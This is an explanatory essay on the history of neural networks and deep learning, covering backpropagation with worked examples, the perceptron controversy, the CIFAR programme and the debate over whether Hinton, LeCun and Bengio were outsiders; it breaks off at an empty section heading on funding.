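# Why deep learning came from outside the mainstream of AI, and how the field's research norms have changed since the 1980s

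## Neural networks, their setbacks and the question of who revived them

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and today's leading AI systems are built with it. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections until the program's answers are good enough to use. The idea is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence, but for much of the time between 1969 and 2012 only a minority of AI researchers pursued it.

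The revival of neural networks came largely from outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, whose departments had defined AI but mostly worked on other methods. *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, traces the revival to groups under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun at New York University, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. Major recognition came late. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). There is some doubt, however, about whether these researchers were outside the mainstream.

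### What a neural network computes

Each unit multiplies each input number by a weight (the strength of that input's connection) and adds up the results. For example, a unit might have two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, representing the brightness of two dots in an image. If the weights are 0.4 and −0.2, the output is 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the right answer for this image is 1, the output is 0.7 too low, and a common measure of the error, half the square of the gap, is 0.245.

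Training changes the weights to reduce the error. The first weight's input is twice as large as the second weight's input, so a small change to the first weight has twice the effect, and it gets twice the correction. If each weight moves by a tenth of the gap times its input, the first goes from 0.4 to 0.47 and the second from −0.2 to −0.165. The output rises to about 0.39 and the error falls to about 0.188. The program repeats this over many examples in small steps, because a large step that improves the answer for one image may worsen it for another.

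So far there is only one layer of weights, and a simple rule is enough. Suppose, though, that the input of 1.0 is itself the output of an earlier unit, which receives 2.0 through a weight of 0.5. The examples include the right final answer but not what this earlier unit should produce, which is why researchers call it a hidden unit. This makes it difficult to work out how its weight should change.

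Backpropagation works this out backwards from the error. The final output is 0.7 too low. The hidden unit affects it through a weight of 0.4, so the correction that reaches the hidden unit is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The earlier weight multiplies an input of 2.0, so its share is 0.28 × 2.0 = 0.56, and adding a tenth of that raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.556. Correcting all three weights together brings the output to about 0.44 and the error to about 0.157. The same multiplication would carry the correction to any layer further back.

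The general version appears in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method popular. Write $y_i$ for the output of unit $i$, $x_j$ for the total input to unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ for the weight between them and $E$ for the error. Then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, y_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}.$$

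The left-hand equation gives the correction for a weight, and the right-hand one extends the calculation to the layer below. Units in the paper also apply a curved function to their total before sending it on, which adds a factor to each step. The curve is essential because without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

In one of the paper's demonstrations, a network with six on-off inputs, two hidden units and one output learned to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so the task is impossible without a hidden layer. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and the training procedure swept 1,425 times through all 64 possible patterns. The procedure, not a programmer, arrived at the final weights, which were equal in size and opposite in sign on either side of the middle. A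 symmetrical pattern therefore cancels to zero in both hidden units, which stay off, and the output comes on. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel.

The three men were not the first to have the idea, and the paper credits independent variants to David Parker and to LeCun. It also concedes that adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error can end in a local minimum, where the error is not the lowest possible. There was no proof that this would not happen, only the experience that bad local minima were rare.

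### The methods that neural networks had to displace

Connectionism is the research tradition that looks for intelligence in networks of simple units. Its main rival was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. A symbolic program about families would store who is whose parent and a rule that a parent's sister is an aunt, then derive the rest by logic. In the 1980s, companies sold symbolic AI as expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

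Rumelhart and his co-authors gave their method the same sort of material without any rules. They trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees, and it got the other four right. After training, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation and a third encoded the branch of the family, though the inputs contained none of these categories.

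There were only four test questions, and Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call this "toy data" in *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture. But they use it to show where the two traditions disagree, which is over how concepts are represented. In symbolic AI, a symbol has no internal structure, and its meaning lies in its relations to other symbols. In a network, each concept is a list of numbers, and similar concepts get similar lists, so what the network has learned about Tuesday carries over to Thursday without anyone writing a rule.

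By the 1990s neural networks had new competitors. The market for expert systems had collapsed, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Much of the field turned to probability. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks linked beliefs to observations and updated the probabilities as evidence came in. Fred Jelinek's speech group at IBM had dropped hand-written grammar and instead used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. Support vector machines, a learning method with strong mathematical guarantees, were used for many of the tasks that neural networks might have done.

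These rivals make the second decline harder to explain than the first. Symbolic AI researchers had little use for learning from examples, so they understandably dismissed networks. The statisticians of the 1990s, however, believed in learning from data as firmly as Hinton did. Their objections to neural networks were narrower. They could not match the weights to identifiable pieces of knowledge, and they had no theoretical guarantee that training would find a good answer.

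### From the perceptron to 2026

Neural networks were out of favour twice, roughly from 1969 to the early 1980s and from the mid-1990s to 2011. The main dates from these periods and the years around them are as follows.

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" ran the New York Times headline that Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls. The machine had 400 light sensors and a single layer of 512 adjustable weights.
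- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of such single-layer machines in their book *Perceptrons*. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks.
- 1986: The backpropagation paper set off a second wave of interest. A dedicated conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), started the following year, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR built a digit reader from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines.
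- Mid-1990s to 2011: Interest drained away again. A computer vision researcher, introducing the 2012 paper for Communications of the ACM, remembers the joke that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, of all places.
- 2012: AlexNet, a network by Hinton and two of his students, won the ImageNet competition in image recognition by a wide margin, and computer vision switched to deep learning within a few years.
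- 2026: Large neural networks dominate AI, and companies build most of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits industry with over 90% of notable models and estimates that the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Some critics dispute the choice of 2012 as the turning point. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects that a network of the same general type had already beaten human performance in a traffic sign contest in 2011, running on graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that were built for video games and perform many calculations at once). This moves the date by only a year, so the objection matters more for who gets the credit.

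In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tried to measure the split between the two traditions. They collected about 106,000 publications containing terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and about 66,000 containing terms such as "expert system" or "logic programming", and charted the ratio of cited work in the two sets over time. In a separate set of publications that mention "artificial intelligence", they linked the 100 most cited authors by how often papers cited them together. Those authors fell into two clusters, which fits the picture of two communities that read different work. But neither list of search terms includes support vector machines or Bayesian networks, so the ratio compares neural networks only with symbolic AI. This makes it less useful for studying the second lean period, when the strongest competition came from statistics.

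### Three senses of "outsider"

A researcher can be an outsider in three senses. An outsider by institution works away from the leading AI departments. An outsider by method works on something that most of the field has given up or never took up. An outsider by discipline or credentials trained in another subject or lacks the usual qualifications. Actual careers show that someone can be an outsider in one sense but not another, yet people who tell this history as a victory of outsiders tend to conflate the three.

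Hinton's methods put him outside mainstream AI for decades, but his institutional record is mixed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Former CMU Faculty Geoffrey Hinton Awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) lists him on its computer science faculty from 1982 to 1987. That period covers both the backpropagation paper and the Boltzmann machine, an earlier network that The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* dates to 1983–85. He therefore did this work in one of the three departments where symbolic AI was based. He then left for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. That objection was political, so it would be wrong to count his move as exile for an unpopular theory.

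Hinton's training was also partly outside AI and partly within it. His University of Toronto biography lists a first degree in experimental psychology from Cambridge and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh, about as orthodox a qualification as the field could offer. He does not romanticise working outside the mainstream. Asked about American science in *Geoffrey Hinton* (Callaway, 2026), he said that really revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students "working in a well-informed group at a leading university". He was defending universities against the Trump administration at the time, but the remark describes the AlexNet team quite well.

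LeCun is the weakest example of an outsider by discipline. Meta's company profile, *Yann LeCun*, lists an engineering diploma and a doctorate in computer science, both from Paris. After a postdoctoral stay in Toronto, he joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in 1988, and by 1996 he headed a research department there. He moved to New York University in 2003. He was an outsider in the sense that none of these places belonged to the MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon circle. But he was hardly on the fringe of science, since he headed a department at one of the world's best-known industrial laboratories and his system was reading cheques for banks. His methods placed him in the same minority as Hinton.

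Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet dataset, reverses the pattern because she trained partly outside computer science but held posts as central as any in the field. According to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Fei-Fei Li*, she moved from China to the United States at 15, earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Princeton and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Caltech, and taught at Illinois and Princeton before Stanford hired her in 2009. She directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. According to a Caltech alumni profile, one of her two doctoral advisers was a neuroscientist and the other an AI professor.

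Fei-Fei Li was not working on neural networks, but her approach to data was outside the mainstream. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes her recollection that in 2012 she and most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She disagreed with most of the field about data, wanting millions of labelled images when others worked with thousands, and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Whether someone counts as an outsider by method therefore depends on which part of the method you consider, and the 2012 result needed unorthodox views on more than one part.

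There are four competing explanations of the revival. The most familiar credits a stubborn minority who kept working on neural networks through the lean decades, when most of their colleagues had moved on. Others argue that the pioneers were never so isolated, since they had university posts, funders, conferences and neighbouring disciplines that took them seriously. A third explanation is that the ideas of the 1980s were largely good enough, but researchers lacked the computing power and data to make them work. The fourth credits public benchmarks, shared tasks with a common dataset and score, where sceptics could see an unpopular method win.

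## The view that a persistent minority kept the idea alive

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio mostly explain the revival this way themselves. In their account, the minority also put up with low standing in the field and trained the students who finally showed that neural networks worked. Cade Metz gives much the same account in his popular history *Genius Makers* (2021), and he calls his subjects "mavericks" in the subtitle.

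Hinton put this view most bluntly in a joint interview that the three gave at the NIPS conference in 2014: "The three of us all knew they were ultimately going to be the answer." KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015) summarises the interview, and Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes the remark. Their approach had succeeded by then, so the remark is weak evidence of what anyone knew in 1995. Hinton's 1992 article in Scientific American is better evidence. Sandusky quotes its prediction that research on learning would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution had found, and that many new applications would follow. Hinton gave no date, but he published the prediction before the approach had had any great success.

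Hinton's disagreement with the majority goes back to his doctorate at Edinburgh. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had taken up neural networks but gave them up for symbolic AI around the time Hinton arrived in 1972. Hinton told Galanos (2024) in an interview that many of their meetings were shouting matches. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if nothing worked within six months, and then asked for another six. His first talk, in 1973, described a network that could do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Colleagues had told him that intelligence depended on recursion and that networks couldn't do it. When he showed them one that could, they asked why anyone would bother, since ordinary programs did it easily.

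The minority had reasons to persist besides stubbornness. Critics argued that a network that learns by small corrections would get stuck in a local minimum, but Hinton complains that they never checked. A network that has stopped improving may be in a local minimum, but it may also be on a plateau or at a saddle point, where the error still falls in some directions. Anyone could have found out which by measuring the curvature around the solution. The majority's argument was plausible, but on this question the minority's practical experience, described in the 1986 backpropagation paper, was a better guide.

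### Toronto and the second decline

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, some years before the second decline. *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018) reports that, besides missile defence, his reasons for leaving the United States included American intervention in Central America. He and his wife planned to adopt two children from South America and did not want to raise them in a country involved in that conflict. He also disliked the Defense Department's role as the main funder of American AI research. He had received military funding himself, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a grant of $394,843 from the Office of Naval Research for 1986 and 1987, which he shared with the psychologist James McClelland.

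Hinton also came to Canada partly for a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly public body that supports groups of researchers spread across universities, as he told Do (2025) in *Reach 2025*. He recalled to Galanos that Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, had thought neural networks were nonsense but wanted one person in the department at Carnegie Mellon working on them in case he was wrong.

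Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, remembers about ten students in the Toronto group in the early 2000s. "We were outsiders, but we also felt like we had a rare insight," he told Onstad. Hinton thinks the field's unpopularity helped him recruit, because the few students who believed in neural networks had almost nowhere else to go. He said he could choose among people with good judgment, joking that "good judgment means they agreed with me". The advantage was real, because an unpopular subject may send a large share of its best students to the same laboratory instead of spreading them over dozens, as a popular subject does.

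Hinton's CV lists 14 students who finished doctorates with him between 1987 and 1994, but only ten in the longer period from 1995 to 2005. Part of the drop is due to his spending 1998 to 2001 in London, where he set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. The thesis titles are better evidence, because they show that some of the best students even in Hinton's own laboratory were working on rival methods. Carl Rasmussen wrote in 1996 about Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves to data, and Brendan Frey wrote in 1997 about Bayesian networks. These records are more reliable than most of the anecdotes because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

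LeCun gives a darker account in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, calling these years a "black period" when people mocked neural networks as well as ignoring them, and saw researchers like him as "marginal crazy people". He also says he stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002. His employer, AT&T, had directed him to other work, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us*, and one of his projects was a format for compressing scanned documents. Any unbroken effort therefore came from the group as a whole, since one of the three people most famous for persisting spent six of the leanest years on other work.

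Stories about rejected papers are common, but few are easy to check, because conferences rarely publish what they turn down. The joke about paper titles at NIPS, for instance, is a recollection from after the revival. A better-documented case comes from 2012, at the very end of the period, when LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, over its reviews, and his letter of complaint to the organisers became public. Hinton, at least, could publish throughout. His CV lists 27 refereed journal papers from 1995 to 2005, including one in Science, although some were on other subjects and a CV leaves out rejected papers. The blog post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* discussed several papers from one of the main machine learning conferences. These records fit the view that neural network research was unpopular but could still be published.

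The majority had good reasons to work on other methods in the 1990s. Hinton himself said in the 2014 interview that those methods were easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems. Researchers elsewhere had also tried and failed to extend LeCun's success with handwritten digits to other tasks.

### The CIFAR programme

The persistent minority eventually got an institution of its own. CIFAR opened in 1982 and started its first programme, on AI and robotics, a year later. CIFAR's anniversary history, *It's only impossible until it's not*, places Hinton in that first cohort, but his CV and Sandusky date his fellowship to 1987. The fellowship lapsed in 1998, when he went to London, and resumed in 2004 with a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception.

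Hinton proposed the programme with several others, including Bengio and David Fleet, a computer vision researcher. In July 2002 he had organised a CIFAR workshop in Toronto on the future of machine learning, and in 2003 the institute gave him $10,000 to develop a proposal. About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, made the case in Vancouver to Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programmes to fund. Silverman, a physician, did not share the prevailing view in computer science that the idea was hopeless, and he liked the group's ambition and willingness to risk its reputation.

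The proposal was to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the answers to build computer systems that learn in similar ways. The early members Sandusky names include LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov from the international side, and Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas from Canada. Zemel, Frey and Salakhutdinov were all Hinton's doctoral students at some point, so the programme partly served to keep an existing circle together.

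In practice it consisted largely of meetings. Hinton lists one to three workshops in most years, on topics such as object recognition, energy-based learning and visual attention, and a five-day summer school every year from 2005 to 2011. The first summer school took 28 students, chosen by competition. Most of the December workshops were in Vancouver, where NIPS also met that month, and when NIPS moved to Spain in 2011 the workshop moved too. This saved on travel and let members argue among themselves before joining the wider field for the rest of the week.

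Hinton's CV, the primary source for the budget, lists $2.5 million for the five years from 2004 and another $2.5 million for a five-year renewal in 2009, or $500,000 a year. These are probably Canadian dollars, since he marks several other grants as American. Other accounts vary widely, and some give about $10 million over ten years, twice the total in the CV. The money was divided among members in several countries, so it could not have paid for many salaries or much equipment.

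Hinton had other backers besides CIFAR, although popular accounts sometimes describe it as the only one. The Gatsby Foundation committed £10 million over ten years to his London unit in 1998, in the middle of the second decline, and from 2002 he held a government research chair worth $200,000 a year for seven years. CIFAR's money mattered mainly because it paid for people in different laboratories to keep meeting, whereas a normal research grant paid for a laboratory.

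### Training a network one layer at a time

The group's best-known result came two years into the programme. Training a network with many layers from random weights usually gave worse results than training a shallow one, partly because corrections shrank as they passed back from the output. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the correction by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation curve, and the S-shaped curve in common use had a slope of at most ¼. Along a single path with weights of 1, five layers therefore shrink a correction by a factor of at least 4⁵ = 1,024, so the layers nearest the input barely learn.

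In 2006 Hinton published two papers that offered a way round this, one with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh and the other with Salakhutdinov. Their method trains the layers one at a time and, at first, needs no labels. It starts with a restricted Boltzmann machine, which connects the pixels of an image to one layer of hidden units but has no connections among the pixels or among the hidden units.

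The program shows it an image, and each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on the pixels. The program then runs the same connections in reverse, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image, and lets the hidden units respond to this reconstruction. Write $v_i$ for pixel $i$, $h_j$ for hidden unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight between them, $b_j$ for a constant that sets how easily unit $j$ switches on, $\sigma$ for the S-shaped curve and $\varepsilon$ for a small step size. Then

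$$p(h_j = 1) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\big).$$

The angle brackets denote averages. If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the real images but only 40% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.2ε. The weights keep changing until, on average, each pair is on together as often for the reconstructions as for the real images. The hidden units have to learn regularities such as strokes and edges, because they hold too little information to rebuild the image any other way.

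The program then freezes these weights, treats the hidden units' activity as a new set of images, and trains another layer on it. It can repeat this for as many layers as the designer wants. A final round of training adjusts the whole stack with labelled examples, usually by backpropagation. By then the early layers already contain useful features, so the weak corrections that reach them only have to improve those features.

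On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network in the first paper misread 1.25% of 10,000 test images. A support vector machine misread 1.4% and the best ordinary network about 1.5%. None of the three was given information about which pixels were neighbours. The network in the first paper misread only about 15 fewer images than the support vector machine, which seems too small a difference to change the direction of a field.

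The theory probably mattered more. Neural networks' critics in statistics had wanted guarantees in the 1990s, and this stack of layers was also a probability model. The paper proved that, under certain conditions, each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data. The guarantee was limited, and the conditions did not all hold in practice, but it was the kind of result the critics had wanted. The method also gave other researchers a procedure to try. Bengio's group soon found that simpler networks worked about as well for the layer-by-layer training, and Hinton's students applied the approach to speech recognition.

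Within about six years, most researchers had stopped training networks layer by layer on unlabelled data. They replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the total is positive, so corrections no longer shrink by a factor of four at every layer. With these units, better starting weights, more labelled examples and GPUs, plain backpropagation could train a deep network from scratch. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton acknowledge in their Turing lecture that rectified units made the layer-by-layer stage unnecessary, and AlexNet did without it. Language models later returned to training on unlabelled data, but not one layer at a time.

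The discovery that revived interest in deep networks mainly led people, including some outside the group, to think the networks were worth another try. Those people then found simpler ways to train them, and the original discovery was not what made deep networks work. This doesn't fit well with the story of a minority who knew the answer.

### What a small group could contribute

Much of what the group knew was not in its papers. When LeCun was finishing his doctorate in Paris in 1987, there was no standard software for neural networks, so he and a student, Léon Bottou, wrote their own simulator. LeCun recalls in an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that he spent much of his postdoctoral year in Toronto completing it, and that Hinton thought he was getting nothing done. He used the simulator to build his first convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights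 at every position in an image. Someone who read the papers could learn the design but would still have had to write the software.

The use of GPUs spread in a similar way. Hinton says Richard Szeliski, who had finished a doctorate with him in 1988, told him in about 2006 how well they suited neural networks. In 2009 Hinton told an audience of about a thousand at NIPS to buy GPUs because they made programs run about 30 times faster. CIFAR held a workshop on the subject in Toronto in May 2011. Hinton's tip came from a former student rather than a publication. Former students can remain useful contacts in this way long after they leave.

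People who believe in an approach can also criticise each other's work without first demanding a defence of the whole approach. Hinton had spent years at Edinburgh defending neural networks. In his interview with Mitchell, he calls his 1978 move to San Diego, where colleagues thought networks were at least worth considering, "a huge liberation". Bengio stayed at Hinton's house whenever he had work in Toronto, and the two took long walks. These are good conditions for trying out half-formed ideas, though there is little evidence of how tough the criticism was. LeCun says that when he and Hinton met in 1985 they could finish each other's sentences, and people who think that much alike may not be the best placed to find each other's mistakes.

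It also had a drawback. LeCun and his friends jokingly called themselves the "deep learning conspiracy", and Schmidhuber took up the phrase in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, where he accuses the three of citing each other heavily and giving too little credit to others. Members of close groups tend to read and cite their friends, so the charge is plausible whatever the merits of the particular cases.

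CIFAR's funding came in five-year blocks and did not depend on a product. The participants rate the programme highly. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) repeats a 2014 remark in which Hinton called it "crucial" because of the exchange of ideas. LeCun went further in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, saying "This is really where the deep learning revolution started". But both remarks appear in publicity, from the programme's funder and from LeCun's employer, and nobody can test what would have happened between 2004 and 2012 without the programme.

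The strongest evidence for this view is the record of students the minority trained. Teh and Osindero finished their doctorates with Hinton in 2003 and 2004, shortly before writing the 2006 paper with him. In 2009 two more of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a deep network could do one part of speech recognition, matching sounds to units of speech, slightly better than the existing technology. According to Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two graduate students spent that summer on a project at Microsoft and within months matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another student took the method to Google, which put it into Android phones by 2012. Companies could adopt the technique this quickly because they could hire people already trained in it. If the last laboratories had closed in 2000, each company would first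 have had to train its own researchers.

### The others who persisted

All this testimony comes from people who turned out to be right, which limits what it can show about persistence. If 20 small groups each stuck with an unpopular idea and only one succeeded, interviews with the successful group would show that it had persisted, but not that the other 19 had persisted and failed. To find out whether persistence helps, one has to study the groups that failed as well.

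Genetic algorithms and artificial life offer comparisons from the same years. Genetic algorithms start with a set of candidate solutions, score them, recombine parts of the better ones and repeat, in imitation of natural selection. Artificial life, which Christopher Langton founded and the Santa Fe Institute promoted, was the study of life through simulation. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves with occasional mutations and competed for memory and processor time. Ray reported that they evolved in the same patterns as living populations, only much faster.

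Like neural networks, artificial life and genetic algorithms had committed founders, an institute and a good analogy with biology. In a 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark counted artificial life, in a broad sense that included genetic algorithms, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and connectionism. An observer that year would have had no obvious reason to expect more from neural networks than from the other two. According to Communications of the ACM, artificial life then declined as a unified discipline, though some of its work continued in systems biology. Genetic algorithms found uses in optimisation but never became the dominant approach to AI.

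The comparison is imperfect because nobody has counted how many people stayed in each field or for how long, but the methods themselves differed in a way that had nothing to do with their supporters' character. Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every weight from a single example. A genetic algorithm uses only a score for each complete candidate, which is very little information when there are millions of weights to set. Faster computers made larger problems feasible for both methods, but backpropagation's supporters happened to have stuck with the one that gained far more from the added speed.

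The same researcher could also persist with both a successful idea and a less successful one. Hinton told Mitchell that in the early 1980s he thought backpropagation "a silly idea" compared with the Boltzmann machine. He withdrew at the last minute as an author of the books that made connectionism widely known, because backpropagation was their main subject. He now calls the Boltzmann machine "a great idea that never worked that well". He backed both ideas against the majority with similar confidence, but only one became the basis of modern AI.

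David Willshaw was one of the few people at Edinburgh who believed in neural networks when Hinton was a student. Around 1970 he designed a memory made from simple on-off units, about a decade before John Hopfield's better-known network. Hinton told Galanos that Willshaw never got the credit he deserved. Willshaw's interests later moved towards the nervous systems of animals. Hinton thinks he survived as a student only because his father and his supervisor both belonged to the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to get rid of him. If he is right, social connections partly determined who could keep working on neural networks.

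Hinton's rule is "You shouldn't give up on your belief until you understand why you are wrong." It is a good rule for someone with a sound idea, but a believer in artificial life could have followed it just as faithfully. It also did not require Hinton to know what was holding neural networks back. He was right that they would work, but for much of the time he did not know what they needed. Onstad writes that Hinton had always seen the lack of computing power as the main problem. But when Mitchell described the long wait for more data and computing power, Hinton replied that they had not realised "that that was the main problem". Hinton's own account deserves more weight, partly because it is less flattering.

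Defenders of the persistence story can accept all of this and still argue that persistence was necessary, though not sufficient, because somebody had to know how to use the faster chips and larger datasets to train networks. That is reasonable, but it supports the need for some persistent minority more than for this particular one. When LeCun searched the libraries around 1980, almost all the recent work he could find on neural networks was Japanese, because researchers in Japan had continued after those in the West stopped. In the second lean period, Schmidhuber's group in Lugano was working outside the CIFAR circle, and its network won the traffic sign contest a year before AlexNet. Without the Toronto group, the revival would probably still have happened, though perhaps some years later and led by other people.

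Persistence is best at explaining where the breakthrough happened and how quickly others could take it up, but chance played a part even there. According to Hinton, LeCun saw that a neural network could win the ImageNet competition and tried to interest the students and postdocs in his laboratory, but they all declined. In Toronto, Sutskever insisted on entering, although Hinton, who had defended neural networks for 40 years, "didn't really want to work on it".

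## The view that the pioneers were less isolated than the story says

Some researchers continued to work on neural networks throughout the 1970s, mostly outside AI, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). In the usual account, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that neural networks could not work, and the few researchers who disagreed were left on their own. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist at Edinburgh, checked this account by interviewing researchers from both sides in the United States in 1989, including some who had built neural network machines in the early 1960s. He concluded that the field was in crisis by about 1965 and that Minsky and Papert's book proved less than people later remembered.

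### What Minsky and Papert proved

The output unit of a perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is above a threshold. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, it can compute "and". If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are 1.

Exclusive-or is harder. The unit should switch on when exactly one input is active, and stay off when both or neither are. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights and $\theta$ for the threshold. The four possible inputs then require

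$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta \geq \theta$, so the sum of the weights must be above the threshold, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

One hidden unit solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are active, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit keeps its two direct weights of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. One active input gives it a total of 1, so it switches on. Two active inputs give it 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

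The limits of single-layer networks were known before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain them and pointed out that more layers would remove them. Minsky and Papert's contribution was to show how severe the limits became for whole images. In the machines they studied, light sensors fed a set of intermediate units through fixed connections, and learning changed only the weights from those units to the output. They asked how many sensors an intermediate unit had to be connected to for the machine to do a given task.

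One of their tasks was to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The figure might consist of three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If the two strokes go to different lines, the figure is in one piece, but if they go to the same line, the remaining line is separate. If each intermediate unit sees only a small patch of the image, so that none can see both ends, the total at the output is a contribution from the left end plus one from the right end plus a constant. But the correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two ends, so the contradiction above applies again.

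Letting units take input from scattered points rather than a patch did not help much. For an image of 100 by 100 points, some units had to be connected to many hundreds of them. To tell whether the number of active points was odd or even, at least one unit had to be connected to every point. An ordinary computer program could do either task with very little memory.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker one of it as a useful machine. Block's stronger objection was that perceptron researchers had regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure.

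The book gave one paragraph, and no theorem, to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. They also allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. A careful reader in 1969 would have seen that they had proved results about one kind of machine and were guessing about the others.

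### A field in trouble before the book

The guess was plausible because the people who most wanted to train several layers had already failed. In 1962, Rosenblatt published a list of 15 unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections in a network. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to the problem of connectedness. The public remembers him for overselling his machine, which he sometimes did with reporters, but his technical writing was frank about the machine's weaknesses.

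Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a good rule for training one layer of a neural network and spent years looking for one that could train two. "We tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran. By the mid-1960s he had moved to other kinds of engineering. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas for its neural network machine. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey instead.

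Olazaran draws the fairly radical conclusion, shared by his school of sociology, that technical superiority results from the end of a scientific controversy and so cannot cause that end. His interviews seem to support a more moderate view. Three groups tried to train multilayer networks and none found a general method, which is an ordinary technical reason to work on something else. But he is right that many people came to believe this failure showed that no method existed, when it did not.

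### Who had the money

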